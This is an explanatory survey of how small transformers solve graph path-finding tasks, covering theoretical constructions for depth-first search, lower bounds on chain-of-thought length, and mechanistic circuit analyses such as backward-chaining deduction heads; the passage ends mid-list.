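# How small transformers find paths in graphs by writing out the nodes they visit

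## The task: finding a path one written node at a time

Path finding is the problem of getting from one point of a network to another by following the network's links. Textbook algorithms solve it quickly. Researchers still train small versions of the transformer, the design behind current language models, to find paths because this is about the simplest task that requires several reasoning steps, each depending on the last. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, state the connection to reasoning exactly. If each link from A to B stands for the rule "if A, then B", a route from a known fact to a goal is a proof of the goal.

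Researchers use this task because a program can generate as many new graphs as training requires and compute the right answer for each. The models are also small enough to examine in detail. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies one with six layers and 1.2 million parameters. Because such a model writes its answer one node at a time, a researcher can work out what it must have computed before writing each node, then look for that result inside the model.

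### Graphs and edge lists

A *directed graph* is a set of nodes together with a set of edges, each running one way from one node to another. If there is an edge u→v, then v is a child of u, and u is a parent of v. A *path* is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next, and a node is *reachable* from another if some path leads to it. One small graph will serve as the example throughout:

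7→3, 3→9, 7→5, 5→2, with start 7 and goal 2.

Two edges leave node 7, one to node 3 and one to node 5. Node 3 leads only to node 9, where the path ends. Node 5 leads to node 2, the goal, so the only path from 7 to the goal is 7 5 2.

A transformer receives the graph as an *edge list*, which writes each edge as a pair of tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, and here each node name is one token. For the example, the list might be "5 2, 7 3, 3 9, 7 5", with a marker between pairs and the goal and start nodes after the last pair. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, put the start node last, so the prompt ends with the node from which the next move departs.

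The order of the pairs is normally random. If it were fixed, a model could learn where in the list the answer appears and ignore the graph (Frydenlund, 2024, *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*). The node numbers are also arbitrary, and experiments usually draw new ones for every graph so that nothing a model learns about node 7 in one example carries over to the next.

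### What a transformer does with the list

The model turns each token in the text into a vector, and each layer adds to every token's vector. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two additions per layer: attention carries information from one position to another, and a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. It then writes one token at the end of the text and runs again.

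One such run through all the layers is a *forward pass*. The fixed number of layers caps how many dependent operations fit into a forward pass, but the number of written tokens has no such cap.

Each attention layer has one or more *heads* working in parallel, and many of these small models have just one per layer. A head computes three more vectors at each position, called the query, the key and the value. Roughly, the query encodes what information to look for, the key encodes what a position can be matched on, and the value is the content that gets copied if the match succeeds. The head compares one position's query q with the key k of every position it may read, and gives each of those positions a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√m), where m is the number of entries in each of these two vectors. The weights add up to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, applies a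 linear map, and adds the result to the vector at the querying position. When one key matches far better than the rest, the average is close to a copy of the value at that key's position. Heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that earlier heads have altered, so one lookup can build on another.

Most language models also apply a *causal mask*, which prevents each position from reading anything that comes after it. In the pair "5 2", the position of the 2 can read the 5, but not vice versa, so a causal model must assemble an edge at its second node or later. Frydenlund points out that if the start and goal come after the edge list, nothing the model stores at the list's positions can depend on them. Saparov and colleagues drop the mask in their main experiments because their edges come in random order and it helps if every token can read every other. We therefore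 can't assume that their circuits are comparable to those of causal models.

The best-known mechanism built from these parts is the *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) describes it as two attention heads in successive layers that complete a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the heads raise the probability of B. Suppose the model in the example has just written 5, and the edge list contains the pair "5 2". In the earlier layer, a head at the position of the 2 reads the token before it and stores the information "preceded by 5". In the later layer, the query from the newly written 5 matches this information, and the head copies out the 2. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single layer is not enough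 because, before the earlier head has acted, the 2 in the list and the newly written 5 share no information that could produce a match.

The same operation on an edge list is an *edge lookup*. Attention finds the edge that begins at the current node and copies the node at its other end. However, the 5 also appears in the list as the second half of "7 5", and whatever follows it there is not its child. The markers between edges help distinguish the two roles. Brinkmann and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each node two different tokens, one for the beginning of an edge and one for the end.

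Node 7 is the larger complication because two edges begin there. An edge lookup from 7 matches both 3 and 5 and doesn't favour either. To pick the right one, the model needs information about what lies further along the graph, and the experiments differ mainly in where they let the model compute it.

### Three ways to write the answer

For the same prompt, researchers have trained models to produce three kinds of output:

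- the single next node: 5
- the *path output*: 7 5 2
- a *search trace*, with its dead end left in: 7 3 9 3 7 5 2

In the main task of Saparov and colleagues, the model predicts only the next node, so its layers have to do the entire search in one forward pass. They have to determine that 2 can be reached from 5 but not from 3, without any written nodes to store partial results.

The choice between 3 and 5 is just as hard when the model writes out the path, because it must choose before writing anything that bears on the choice. Once it has written 5, it can find 2 with a single edge lookup. The written nodes record the model's choices and its current position, but not the work behind those choices. In a graph with more branching, the model faces the same difficulty at every fork. Brinkmann and colleagues use binary trees of 16 nodes with a leaf as the goal, and stress that their model must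 perform several reasoning steps within one forward pass to choose each next node. The format also doesn't allow backtracking, so a model that writes 3 in the example has failed, whatever it writes next.

The search trace follows *depth-first search* (DFS), a standard algorithm that moves to an unvisited child if there is one and otherwise returns to the parent. In the trace above, the search happens to try 3 first, continues to 9, finds no child there, and returns to 3. Node 3 has no other child, so the search returns to 7, moves to the unvisited node 5, and from there reaches the goal. In Ma and Sojoudi's version, the search stops either when it reaches the goal or when it is back at the start with every branch exhausted, which shows that no path exists.

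Here the layers have much less to do. At each step they need to find the current node's children, rule out those already in the trace, and pick any one that remains. If none remains, they need to find the parent, which is the node written just before the current node's first appearance. None of this depends on where the goal is until the search reaches it. The written nodes serve as the search's memory, recording both which nodes it has visited and the way back.

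A DFS trace can be longer than the path it finds. On a tree with n nodes, a complete depth-first walk out and back takes 2(n−1) steps, as *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* (2026) notes. That is eight steps for the example, but the trace above takes six because it stops at the goal. With a lucky first guess, the trace would be 7 5 2, which takes only two steps and is also valid. Because more than one trace can be valid, Saparov and colleagues, who also ran DFS experiments, accept any next node that the rule allows. Writing 3 after 7 is allowed in a trace but is a mistake in a path output, so the accuracy figures for the two formats do not measure the same thing.

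A related format, *selection-inference*, splits each search step in two. The model first picks a visited node that still has an unvisited child, then names that child. After visiting 7 and 3, for instance, it could pick 7 and then name 5, without first visiting 9 and backtracking.

### Training on correct answers

Models are usually trained on prompts with known answers by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each answer token given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) write the training objective, which training raises, as the sum of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) over the answer positions i, where p is the prompt and r is the correct answer. At test time, the model doesn't receive the correct tokens and continues from its own output.

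In the running example, when the model trains on the output path 7 5 2, it predicts the 2 with "7 5" already given. It can do this by looking up an edge from 5, even if it can't choose correctly between 3 and 5. At test time, the same model may write 3 instead of 5, and the same lookup then takes it to 9.

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned that teacher forcing may not produce a good next-token predictor in the first place. They distinguish this from the more familiar worry that small errors accumulate during generation. If each token is wrong with probability 0.01, a 200-token answer contains at least one error with probability over 0.86. That argument assumes that training has produced a nearly perfect predictor that makes occasional errors in use.

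The *path-star graph* was designed to isolate this concern. It has d separate arms leaving one start node. Each arm has l nodes, counting the start, and the goal is the last node of one arm. The graph has d(l−1) edges and d(l−1)+1 nodes. The running example has d = 2 and l = 3, so it has four edges and five nodes. The first node after the start on each arm is a *leading node*. Choosing among the leading nodes (here 3 and 5) is the only real choice in the task, because every later node follows from the one before it. A blind guess is right with probability 1/d, and next-token training on the path output tends to leave a model at about that accuracy.

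An easy way to solve the task is to start at the goal and work backward. Every node except the start has a single parent, so the route back has no forks. In the running example, this takes only one step, because the parent of 2 is 5, which is the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan list l = 3 as a corner case in which ordinary training can learn the leading node. Their experiments use arms of five nodes or more, where the model has to take several backward steps in sequence before it writes anything. The small example shows how the formats work, but it understates how hard it becomes to choose the leading node.

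A measure of that difficulty for graphs in general is the *lookahead*, the number of steps that a model must search ahead to know which next node is right. Saparov and colleagues define it as

L = min{ |P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ| },

where |P| is the number of edges on the path from start to goal, and the Sᵢ are the other paths out of the start that share no further node with it. The minimum is there because a search can end in two ways: it reaches the goal, or every rival branch runs out and the remaining one must be correct. In the running example both quantities are 2, so L = 2. In a path-star graph all arms have the same length, and L is simply l−1.

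Lookahead matters when interpreting results because most randomly generated graphs require little of it. In the simple random distribution that Saparov and colleagues tried, L was typically 1 or 2, and larger values were exponentially rarer. A model could therefore reach high average accuracy on such graphs with hardly any search.

### Graph in the prompt, graph in the weights

In the experiments described so far, each prompt contains a new graph. Some experiments instead use one fixed graph for all of training, so the model has to store the edges in its weights. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) includes a set-up of this kind. The prompt names only a goal and a start, and the model must say, either immediately or after writing out the nodes in between, whether a path connects them. Writing out the nodes helped most when the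 training paths were shorter than the test paths, so that the model had to join pieces it had seen separately.

Models handle a graph stored in their weights very differently from one given in the prompt, though the two tasks look similar. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) moved the path-star task from the prompt into the weights. They trained a model on the individual edges of one giant path-star graph, and on the leading nodes for three quarters of its arms. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the model then predicted the leading node for arms whose full path it had not been trained on, in some cases with 100% accuracy. Training had moved the vectors for the two ends of an arm, the leading node and the final node, close together, so a chain of up to ten lookups became something like a single comparison.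 A model given a new graph in its prompt has not been trained to arrange that graph's nodes this way, so success with a memorized graph is poor evidence that a model can search a new one.

An experiment can also mix the two settings by accident. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, gave their models an edge list in every prompt, but took all the lists from one larger graph. When the larger graph had ten nodes, the model soon reached 100% accuracy at naming paths in it from the start and goal alone, while its accuracy on the edges in the prompt rose more slowly. With 50 nodes, some of its answers used edges from the larger graph that were not in the prompt. Drawing new random node names for each prompt's graph prevents the model from relying on memorized edges.

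### Looking inside

Researchers cannot tell from a correct answer alone how the model found it, so they look for a *circuit*. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a part of the model's computation, made up of components and the information flowing between them, that produces a given behaviour. The induction head is the standard small example.

Most of the evidence comes from three methods, all of which Brinkmann and colleagues use. A *linear probe* tests whether a simple linear classifier can read a fact, such as which edge ends at a given position, from the model's internal vectors. *Activation patching* tests whether a component affects the output by replacing its values on one prompt with its values from another and measuring how much the prediction changes. *Causal scrubbing* tests a claim about what a component represents by swapping its values between inputs for which the claim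 implies it represents the same thing, then checking whether the model still performs as well.

Probing, patching and scrubbing differ in strength. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Patching shows that a component has an effect but may not show what it encodes. Scrubbing is the most demanding because researchers have to specify in advance which swaps should be harmless under their hypothesis.

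Because the task is so well specified, we can at least partly answer three questions about a transformer trained on it. Which circuit chooses the next node, and how much of the search depends on writing nodes out rather than on that circuit? Which training data and objectives produce such a circuit, when looking up edges alone already predicts most of the answer? And does the circuit persist on larger graphs, where similar models have had more trouble learning to search?

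## Proofs that two layers can search by rereading the written trace

To continue a search trace, a model has to find an unvisited child of the current node or, if none remains, the node's parent. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with two layers can do this on every directed graph, including those with cycles. They specify the weights and show that the highest-scoring node is always a valid move in depth-first search. They also prove all their theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof.

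### Layer 1 copies the preceding token

The construction represents each of the N nodes by a vector with a 1 in that node's coordinate and 0 everywhere else. Every token has four slots for such vectors, plus a few numbers for its position. Nodes in the edge list and nodes in the trace occupy different slots, so layer 2 can distinguish node 5 in the list from node 5 in the trace the model has written.

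In layer 1, each token copies the node held by the token just before it, as in the earlier head of an induction-head circuit. Position i carries the pair (cos iα, sin iα) for a small angle α, and its query is the same pair rotated back by α. The match with position j is then proportional to cos((j−i+1)α), which is largest when j = i−1. Softmax attention still gives other positions a little weight, so the copies are slightly weaker than the originals and contain faint traces of other nodes. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these traces.

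After this layer, the 5 in the pair "7 5" holds the edge 7→5. Each written node also holds the move that led to it, so in the trace 7 3 9 the token 9 holds 3→9. The marker after "7 5" has also copied the 5, so it matches when the current node is 5. But the marker contributes no node of its own, so this match doesn't change any score.

### Layer 2 scores the possible moves

Layer 2 has two heads, and both query from the newest written node. They use *linear attention*, in which the weight on a position is q·k, with no exponential and no division by the total. Each head therefore adds up the weighted values instead of averaging them, so contributions can cancel.

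The forward head adds c₁ to the score of every child of the current node. It also subtracts c₁ from a node's score for each time that node appears in the trace. For a node v, this gives

F(v) = c₁ · [v is a child of the current node] − c₁ · (appearances of v in the trace),

where the square bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. Only an unvisited child ends up with a positive score.

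The backtracking head picks out the written moves that enter or leave the current node. A move that arrived from v adds c₂ to v's score, and a move that left for v subtracts c₂:

B(v) = c₂ · (moves from v to the current node − moves from the current node to v).

If the search has gone from the current node to a child and come back, the two moves cancel. The search has arrived from the parent but has not yet returned to it, so the parent keeps a score of c₂. A ReLU sets negative scores in each head to zero, and the model adds what is left. Because c₁ is larger than c₂, an unvisited child always scores higher than the parent.

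Here are the scores for the running example, with edges 7→3, 3→9, 7→5 and 5→2, start 7 and goal 2. Any node not listed in a row scores zero or less.

| Trace so far | Forward head | Backtracking head | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3: c₁; 5: c₁ | none | 3 |
| 7 3 | 9: c₁ | 7: c₂ | 9 |
| 7 3 9 | none | 3: c₂ | 3 |
| 7 3 9 3 | 9: c₁ − c₁ = 0 | 7: c₂; 9: c₂ − c₂ = 0 | 7 |
| 7 3 9 3 7 | 3: c₁ − 2c₁ = −c₁; 5: c₁ | 3: c₂ − c₂ = 0 | 5 |
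| 7 3 9 3 7 5 | 2: c₁ | 7: c₂ | 2 |

Two nodes tie for the first move, and either is a valid choice. When the search returns to 3 after visiting 9, the contributions from that visit cancel in both heads, and only the parent, 7, has a positive score. The search also handles cycles. If the graph also had an edge 9→7, the forward score of 7 at node 9 would be c₁ − c₁ = 0, and the model would still return to 3.

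The goal does not affect any of these scores, so it does not guide the two-layer model's search. Still, a trace on a graph with N nodes has at most 2N−2 moves, however many edges the graph has. Each forward move enters a new node, so there are at most N−1 of them, and each allows at most one return.

The theorem concerns the highest-scoring node, so it applies to a model that always writes its top choice. A model that samples from its probabilities could still choose an invalid node. With c₁ = 2, for example, the two valid first moves would together get only about 83% of the probability shared among the five nodes. Multiplying c₁ and c₂ by the same large number fixes this.

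### Why one layer needs so much more width

Ma and Sojoudi measure the size of an attention layer as heads × width × precision, where width is the length of each token's vector and precision is the number of bits per coordinate. This is roughly the number of bits the layer can deliver to one position. They prove that a one-layer transformer needs a size of order N² on dense graphs, which have N nodes and on the order of N² edges. Their two-layer construction has a fixed number of heads, a width of about 4N and a precision of order log N, so its size is of order N log N. For 1,000 nodes, N² is a million and N log₂ N is about ten thousand, although the theorems leave out constant factors.

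The construction can't be improved by much, because a model that searches exactly must distinguish between 2^N possible sets of visited nodes, which takes at least on the order of N bits.

The one-layer bound holds even for naming the only child of a node, a much easier task than DFS. The proof uses a standard communication problem called INDEX. Alice has M bits, and Bob has a number between 1 and M. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position. Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her message must be on the order of M bits long.

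Ma and Sojoudi show that a small one-layer transformer would let Alice get away with a shorter message. Suppose her bits are 1, 0, 0, 1 and Bob wants the third. They arrange the bits in a grid with two rows and two columns and turn each into an edge. The edge starts at a node for the bit's row and ends at a node for its column and value, except that Bob's chosen edge starts at a special node q:

- bit 1: a₁ → b₁,₁
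- bit 2: a₁ → b₂,₀
- bit 3: q → b₁,₀
- bit 4: a₂ → b₂,₁

The model must output the child of q. From its answer, b₁,₀, Bob learns that his bit is 0. The grid needs only 3m+1 nodes for m² distinct edges.

Alice knows the second node of every edge, and Bob knows everything else in the prompt. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is built from a sum over all positions. Alice can compute her share of that sum because each of her tokens' contributions depends only on the token, its position and the final query, which is always q. She sends Bob her share for every head, and he adds his own and computes the model's answer. Her message is of order heads × width × precision long, so this product must be at least of order M.

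The argument fails with two layers because, after layer 1, Alice's tokens hold copies of nodes that only Bob knows, so she can no longer compute her share alone.

This result is about width. Ma and Sojoudi don't claim an advantage in parameter count or running time. The weight matrices have on the order of N² entries in both cases, and any model that reads a dense graph must process on the order of N² tokens. The bound also depends on the prompt giving an edge's two nodes as separate tokens. If one token held both, a single layer could match the first node and copy the second.

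### Looking further ahead with more layers

Additional layers let the model use the goal to choose its next node. Ma and Sojoudi define a version of DFS with a look-ahead horizon h. At each step, the model moves to an unvisited child that is at most h−1 edges from the goal, taking the lowest-numbered if there are several. If there is no such child, it follows ordinary DFS. They prove that a transformer with k layers can do this with h = 1 + 2^(k−3), for every k ≥ 3.

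| Layers k | Greatest distance from child to goal | Horizon h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 |
| 7 | 16 | 17 |
| 8 | 32 | 33 |

The horizon roughly doubles with each layer because of *path merging*, in which the model joins stored stretches of path or stored sets of reachable nodes. After layer 2, the record of each edge u→v holds the set of nodes within one step of u and the set within one step of v. The next layer expands each set by adding the nodes within one step of its members, which extends the reach to two steps. Another layer joins two-step sets into four-step sets, and so on. The last layer raises the scores of unvisited children whose sets contain the goal.

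In the running example, three layers are enough to avoid the dead end. The record of 7→3 holds the set {3, 9} for node 3, and the record of 7→5 holds {5, 2} for node 5. The goal, 2, is in the second set, so the model moves straight to 5 and writes 7 5 2.

The theorem does not guarantee shortest paths, because the model checks only whether a child is close enough to the goal and does not compare distances. Ma and Sojoudi give an example with edges u→v, u→g and v→g, where g is the goal and v comes before g in the node order. With a horizon of 2, both children of u qualify, so the model goes through v and takes two moves instead of one.

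The model can enter a dead end that its look-ahead seems to rule out, because it measures distances in the whole graph, including nodes it has already visited. In a graph with edges u→v, v→u, u→w and w→g, node v is three edges from g, but only by way of u. With five layers, both v and w qualify as the next node after u. If v comes first, the model moves there, finds no unvisited neighbor and has to return to u.

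For the same reason, a longer horizon does not by itself guarantee a faster search in the worst case. Ma and Sojoudi prove this guarantee for a stricter rule, which always picks the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes. They measure efficiency as the length of the shortest path divided by the number of moves. If 20 nodes are reachable from the start, the worst-case efficiency under this rule is 3/35 with a horizon of 2 and 18/20 with a horizon of 17. They do not claim that their transformer follows the stricter rule.

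The extra reach also requires more precision, which the formula for h doesn't show. The stored sets are counts of paths, which multiply at every merge, and the precision in the proof grows in proportion to 2^(k−3) log N. The size therefore stays near-linear in N only while the number of layers is fixed. If the horizon grows with the graph to cover every node, the size in this construction is of order N² log N.

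The deeper construction also needs attention without a causal mask, since an edge may need to attend to one later in the list. The two-layer construction works with a causal mask because layer 1 attends only to the previous token and layer 2 attends from the last token to earlier ones.

### Writing more at each step

*Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, from August 2026, gives a different two-layer construction for DFS. The feed-forward network in the first layer determines whether the search advances or returns. It counts the current node's unvisited children, γ, and computes ReLU(γ) − ReLU(γ−1), which is 1 if there is at least one such child and 0 if there is none. In the running example, γ is 2 at the start, 0 at node 9, and 1 when the search is back at 7. In the second layer, one head finds the next unvisited child and the other finds the parent, with only one active at a time.

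The model performs DFS in O(V+E) written steps, where V and E are the numbers of nodes and edges, and in 2(n−1) steps on a tree with n nodes. Each written step is a vector of 6n+3 numbers rather than just a node name. The vector includes the current node, its parent, its neighbours and the full set of visited nodes, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the visited set from the trace at every step, as Ma and Sojoudi's model does. The input is also richer, with one token per node that lists all of that node's neighbours. The construction also multiplies parts of a vector with each other, which the ordinary linear maps in a transformer don't do.

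Because each step holds so much information, the search can be shorter. A second construction in the same paper runs Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths from a start node by repeatedly visiting the nearest unvisited node. The written vector now includes the best known distance to every node. Layer 1 updates these distances using the edges out of the current node, and layer 2 picks the closest unvisited node with a single attention operation. The search takes exactly V−1 steps if every node is reachable from the start. In the running example, with every edge of length 1, the model could visit 7, 3, 5, 2 and 9, in that order. This takes four steps without backtracking, because consecutive nodes in this trace need not share an edge.

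### Searching without written steps

A transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't determine whether a path exists if it must answer immediately. Such transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with threshold gates. Most complexity theorists believe that reachability in directed graphs is outside this class, though nobody has proved it. Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues note in *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) that the limit holds even if the width grows polynomially with the size of the graph.

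A transformer can decide whether one node in a graph is reachable from another if its depth grows with the logarithm of the graph's size. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that d layers are enough for any graph with up to 2^((d−20)/2) nodes, so two more layers double the size of graph the model can handle. A graph with 1,024 nodes takes 40 layers, and the bound gives no guarantee for the six-layer models common in this research. Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead would cover the same graph with 13 layers, but with the precision drawback described above.

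Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reach a similar result in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) and show that the width can also be small. A transformer with logarithmic depth and width of order N^ε can decide whether a graph is connected, where N is the input size and ε is a small constant. Graph neural networks, which pass messages only along a graph's edges, need a depth of roughly N^(1/4−ε/2) in the same setting. Attention can link any two positions directly, so a transformer can combine information from distant parts of the graph in far fewer rounds.

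*Understanding Transformer reasoning capabilities via graph algorithms* (Sanford and Fatemi, 2024) sorts problems on undirected graphs into three groups. Retrieval tasks need a single layer. Parallelizable tasks, including connectivity, need logarithmic depth and little width. The third group, which the paper calls search tasks, gains less from parallel computation. Logarithmic depth is still enough for these tasks, but the models need many more parameters.

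These results are also relevant to the path output, because a model's depth limits how far ahead it can search when choosing a branch at a fork.

### How many written steps reachability needs

*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers can't solve problems as hard as reachability if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the size of the input. Like the limit on fixed depth, this result rests on unproven conjectures.

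Tomlinson and colleagues prove a stronger bound without such conjectures, but for a simplified model of a transformer. In this model, wherever the text is split in two, the second part can receive only a short summary of the first, computed without knowledge of the second, and a few individually chosen tokens. If the size of the summary and the number of chosen tokens are both constant, deciding reachability in a graph with m edges takes at least on the order of m written tokens.

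The proof uses many graphs that share decoy tokens, placed so that the model always attends to the decoys. There are more graphs than possible summaries, so two of the graphs must look identical to the model at every written step. The model therefore writes the same trace for both, although their correct answers differ.

In a more realistic version of the model, a graph search that writes on the order of n² tokens solves the problem on a graph with n nodes. This matches the lower bound for dense graphs. It is not yet known whether on the order of m+n tokens, where m is the number of edges, would be enough for sparse graphs.

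Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, study a different simplification, in which each head reads only the best-matching position. They prove that reachability takes at least on the order of |E| log |V| written steps, where |E| and |V| are the numbers of edges and nodes, even if the graph has no cycles. Their prompts spell out node names in binary, so this bound is proportional to the length of the prompt. Breadth-first search, written out in full, achieves the bound.

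In their proof, Amiri and colleagues turn the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s into a graph problem. One way to do this is to give each position in the string an "even" node and an "odd" node. A 0 connects each node to the next node of the same kind, and a 1 connects it to the next node of the other kind. The node reachable at the end gives the answer, and changing any single bit changes that answer. Amiri and colleagues show that if the trace is much shorter than the input, it is possible to fix part of the input so that every head reads only fixed symbols. The model's answer then no longer depends on the remaining bits, so it must be wrong on some inputs.

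Both bounds seem to conflict with the constructions. On a dense graph with 100 nodes, the edge list can contain 9,900 edges, but Ma and Sojoudi's model needs at most 198 moves. As graphs grow, the number of edges can increase as N², while the length of the trace increases only as N.

The difference comes from how much information each step can use. Tomlinson and colleagues allow a constant number of tokens to cross the cut, whereas Ma and Sojoudi's attention layers can deliver on the order of N log N bits at every step. Each head in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree* reads one position, as in the model of Amiri and colleagues, but that position holds a node's entire list of neighbours instead of a single bit. A count of written steps therefore means little unless the model's width and the graph's format are also given.

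The bounds also help identify which part of path finding is hard. Tomlinson and colleagues show that following a chain of κ links, where each item in a list points to exactly one other, takes only κ written tokens, however long the list is. Following such a chain is repeated edge lookup, the part of path finding that remains once the model has chosen correctly at every fork.

Some evidence suggests that practical models behave as the theory predicts. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on random acyclic graphs of 5 to 35 nodes. The models reached perfect accuracy when they wrote out a breadth-first search, but without one they did no better than chance except on very small graphs. Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a much larger language model from OpenAI, on graphs of up to 101 nodes. Its accuracy soon fell to chance with reasoning switched off but was nearly perfect with reasoning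 on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

GPT-5.2 may not have needed all the tokens it used. When Tomlinson and colleagues switched off its internal reasoning and asked it to reason in exactly 200 words, it was still nearly perfect on graphs with 101 nodes and up to about 300 edges. The lower bounds describe how the required number of tokens grows in the worst case, but they don't give the exact number for a graph of a given size.

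### Whether training finds such weights

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Sanford and Fatemi call these two questions capacity and learnability. In their experiments, graph neural networks had an advantage when training data was scarce, even though transformers can represent solutions to connectivity that graph networks of similar size cannot. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also separates the two questions. It starts from the established result that logarithmic depth is enough for connectivity, then studies what gradient descent learns. Ma and Sojoudi analyse training too, but with layer 1 already in place.

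An ordinary model also might not end up with exactly these weights, because Ma and Sojoudi give every node its own coordinate and their cancellations rely on linear attention. With softmax attention, each head would divide its scores by its own total, so the parent could outscore an unvisited child unless the model compensated.

The lower bounds apply to any model that meets their assumptions, however its weights were set, so training cannot make a narrow one-layer model look up edges reliably in every dense graph. The proofs don't show how a trained model with two or more layers searches. It might subtract visited nodes as in the construction, track them another way, or rely on a shortcut that works only on graphs like those in its training data. Finding out which method it uses requires examining its internals.

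## Circuits that search inside each step

The six-layer model that Brinkmann and colleagues studied has one attention head per layer and writes out paths through binary trees of 16 nodes. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the exact path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The researchers' formula gives about 2 × 10²⁰ labelled trees of this size, so memorisation can't explain the score.

The model's main method is *backward chaining*, which means working from the goal towards the current node, one edge at a time.

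### Climbing one edge per layer

The running example is too small to show the method, so we use a tree in which the path to the goal is 7 5 2 8 4 6 and node 7 has another child, 3. The model has just read the start node, 7, and must write 5 next.

In layer 1, the attention head copies the first node of each edge into the position of the second, so the position of the 6 in "4 6" holds the whole edge 4→6. Brinkmann and colleagues checked this with linear probes scored by F1, which penalises both missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect probe. At the second node, the score for naming the edge rose from 0.11 before the layer to 1.00 after it. At the first node it reached only 0.19, because the causal mask hides the second node.

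The same head also copies the goal to the current position, where a goal probe's score rose from 0.03 to 1.00. The head chooses what to copy in both cases by position, regardless of which nodes are there. This works because every tree has 15 edges, so the goal is at the same position in every prompt. On a tree of a different size, the head would presumably copy from the wrong position.

Attention heads in the later layers move up the tree one edge at a time. Each head attends to the edge that ends at the node most recently reached, then copies the node at the start of that edge. Brinkmann and colleagues call these *deduction heads*, and they work like induction heads in reverse, copying A after the pattern A B … B.

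| Layer | Edge found | Node copied to the current position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 6 (the goal) |
| 2 | 4→6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8→4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2→8 | 2 |
| 5 | 5→2 | 5 |
| 6 | 7→5 | 7 (the current node) |

With six layers, the model can climb at most five edges, because layer 1 only prepares the information. If the start is four edges above the goal, the head in layer 6 stops acting as a deduction head.

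In layer 2, Brinkmann and colleagues could see the match between the goal and the ends of edges directly in the weights. The feed-forward networks made this analysis intractable in later layers, so the researchers relied on causal scrubbing there. They hypothesized that the head in layer ℓ writes the node that is ℓ−1 edges above the goal. If that is all it writes, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node at that height. In the example, the head's output in layer 4 could come from any tree in which node 2 is three edges above the goal.

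For paths of up to five edges, these swaps preserved close to 100% of the model's performance, measured by how far its loss improves on uniform guessing. This is strong evidence about what the heads write, but weaker evidence about how the model then picks the node directly after 7 from the stretch of nodes it has collected.

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly fitted the hypothesis. The last two heads did not, and after the swaps the model confidently predicted wrong nodes. Those two heads must therefore do something else when the goal is out of range.

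### Spare tokens and a fallback

For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores the results at positions whose own tokens it no longer needs, such as the commas between edges or the first nodes of edges that layer 1 has already copied. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions *register tokens*.

Suppose the path is 7 5 2 8 4 6 1 10, with 10 as the goal. After four layers, the current position holds 10, 1, 6 and 4, which are all too far down the path to identify the child of 7. By then, a register that started from 4 holds 4, 8, 2 and 5. The two stretches overlap at 4, so the model can copy the register's stretch to the current position and reach 5, the child of 7. This form of path merging lets the model climb several edges in one layer.

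The registers come before the goal in the prompt, so the causal mask prevents the goal from influencing which nodes they start from. A register's position mostly determines its starting node. For instance, the register at position 36 usually starts from node 6, unless 6 is a leaf or appears only later in the list. Since node names are random, whether any register has climbed a useful part of the path depends partly on luck.

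A linear probe recovered the stretches from the register positions after layer 4 with an F1 of 92.82%. Brinkmann and colleagues derived the probe's labels from the attention patterns, so the result confirms that the attended information arrived, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, they applied activation patching at forks in the tree, replacing the registers' contents with those from another tree. This had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, very little at five, and a clear effect beyond that.

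Patching the registers didn't remove all of the model's ability on long paths, because it also has a fallback that favours children which are not leaves. Probes first detected the current node's children after layer 5, with an F1 of 47.88%, and almost perfectly after layer 6, at 98.20%. The heads in these two layers attend to every edge except those that begin at the current node. Their outputs then change the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities:

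- each attended edge lowers the logit of the node where it ends
- each attended edge raises the logit of the node where it begins
- each node already in the path lowers its own logit

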